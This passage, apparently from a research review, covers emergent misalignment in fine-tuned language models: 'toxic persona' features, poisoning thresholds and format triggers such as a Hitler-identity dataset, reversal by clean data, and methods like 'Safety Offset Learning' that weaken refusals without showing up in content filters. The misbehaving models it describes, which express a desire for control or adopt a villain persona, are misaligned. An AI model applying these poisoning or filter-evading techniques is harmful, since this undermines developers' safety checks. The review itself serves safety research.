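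The feature with the strongest effect activates mostly on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give bad answers included mentions of a "bad boy persona".

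Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Steering shows that these features can control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that training on insecure code changes behaviour mainly through them, because the researchers selected the features for their ability to control it.

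### Rival accounts

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more, which gives this some support. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a base model with no safety training, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

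Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona account more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test prompt was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A model that had simply become evil should misbehave regardless of distance, so they also tested models that had only been instructed to be evil, and found an average correlation of just −0.08 for those models.

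But the four instructed models behind that average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and one of them, Olmo, showed as strong a link with distance as its fine-tuned version did.

A shared "toxic persona" may explain the effects of training on bad advice better than those of training on insecure code. In their Olmo experiments, the direction of internal change after training on insecure code had almost no similarity to the one after training on bad medical advice (−0.04, where 1 would mean identical). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that their insecure-code model more often expressed a desire for control, while their bad-advice models more often gave harmful advice.

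Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that insecure-code training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different people. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. Secure-code training also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the damage. Both this explanation and the persona account could be true.

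### Do other models show it?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Only two of the open models showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in one run. The two consistent models, Qwen3-235B (235 billion weights) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion), were among the largest. The study counted only misbehaviour beyond that of the same model trained on secure code, which is a stricter test than comparing with the model before fine-tuning.

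*Position* (2026), a critique of this research, shows why such a baseline is needed. It fine-tuned models on unusual tastes in art and on toilet humour. Neither is malicious, but 5.9% and 4.5% of the models' coherent answers, respectively, still counted as misaligned.

Costa and Vicente included a secure-code control, and all four of their large models showed a clear gap between the insecure-code and secure-code versions. The table gives average alignment scores out of 100 on the original eight questions.

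| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion weights) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Results differ for smaller models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 13 datasets, one of them insecure code. The insecure-code models averaged a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions. A broader test detected an increase in discriminatory answers, so the original questions can miss changes in behaviour.

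The two newest models in that study, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least across all the datasets, but this is not enough evidence to conclude that newer models are immune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the LoRA training altered the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why it hardly changed. Li and colleagues did find the effect in Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. None of these studies tested the strongest closed models of late 2026.

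### How much insecure code does it take?

Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure answers in a set of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples, or 4,500, were insecure. When the bad examples were subtly wrong health advice, 25% was enough. A backdoor usually needs at most a few hundred poisoned examples, which is far too few to change a model's general behaviour, judging by these results.

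The toxic persona feature was a more sensitive measure than the questions, and its activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad. A team that can monitor such features might get an early warning, although 5% is 25 times the poisoning rate in Aghakhani's experiments.

Misaligned answers are more common when the test prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. When the prompt had no coding cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the mix, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

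The two studies' results probably differ because clean examples, as with backdoors, mainly correct behaviour in the kind of situation they come from. Adding helpful conversations still leaves every coding example insecure, and the coding format in effect becomes a trigger that nobody planted. A specialised code model is used almost entirely in that format, so a safety test made up of ordinary chat questions could miss the problem. However, most fine-tuning sets for code contain plenty of sound code, which should counteract the effect, as it did for Wang and colleagues.

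A small number of examples can be enough to change a model's broader behaviour when they share a distinctive trigger. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixed 90 question-and-answer pairs matching details of Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, with about 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When a prompt asked for that format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 sometimes identified itself as Hitler and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Ninety is a typical number of examples for a backdoor, but these contained no code. Nobody seems to have run the same test with a few hundred insecure files in a large code dataset.

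### Does a little clean data reverse it?

Retraining on a small amount of good data seems to reverse the misalignment, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Retraining on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A team could therefore remove the hostile answers without removing the coding flaw that the attacker wanted.

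Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time (about one in 240) with the Python template, even after 10,000 helpful conversations.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quickly retraining on safe examples works. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice and then on safe advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to fix it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. They tested only one model and did not use insecure code, so Wang's result may still hold.

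Stopping training early is another possible remedy. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in open models, they could have avoided it by stopping once the model had learned at least 90% of the task. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a smaller Qwen model that early stopping would not work, because the skill and the misbehaviour were too closely linked. Even if early stopping prevented misbehaviour outside coding, a team with poisoned training data would still have a model that writes insecure code, because that was the task it learned.

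### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. Researchers have reported this since 2023. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two small models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, though less than training on harmful data did. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in ordinary dense models.

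*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes rewording innocent requests so that the model at first refuses them, then pairing them with their ordinary, harmless answers. Training the model on these pairs can also make it answer requests it should refuse. A filter that looks for harmful content would find little in such a dataset.

The cause is still under study. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that steers requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can come back. *RefusalGuard* offers a training method that preserves refusals much better, but in a related test on harmful data, its model solved fewer mathematics problems than one trained with ordinary LoRA. Even after fine-tuning on clean code, a team should repeat its refusal tests, including requests for malware, which a code model is more likely to receive than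 most models.
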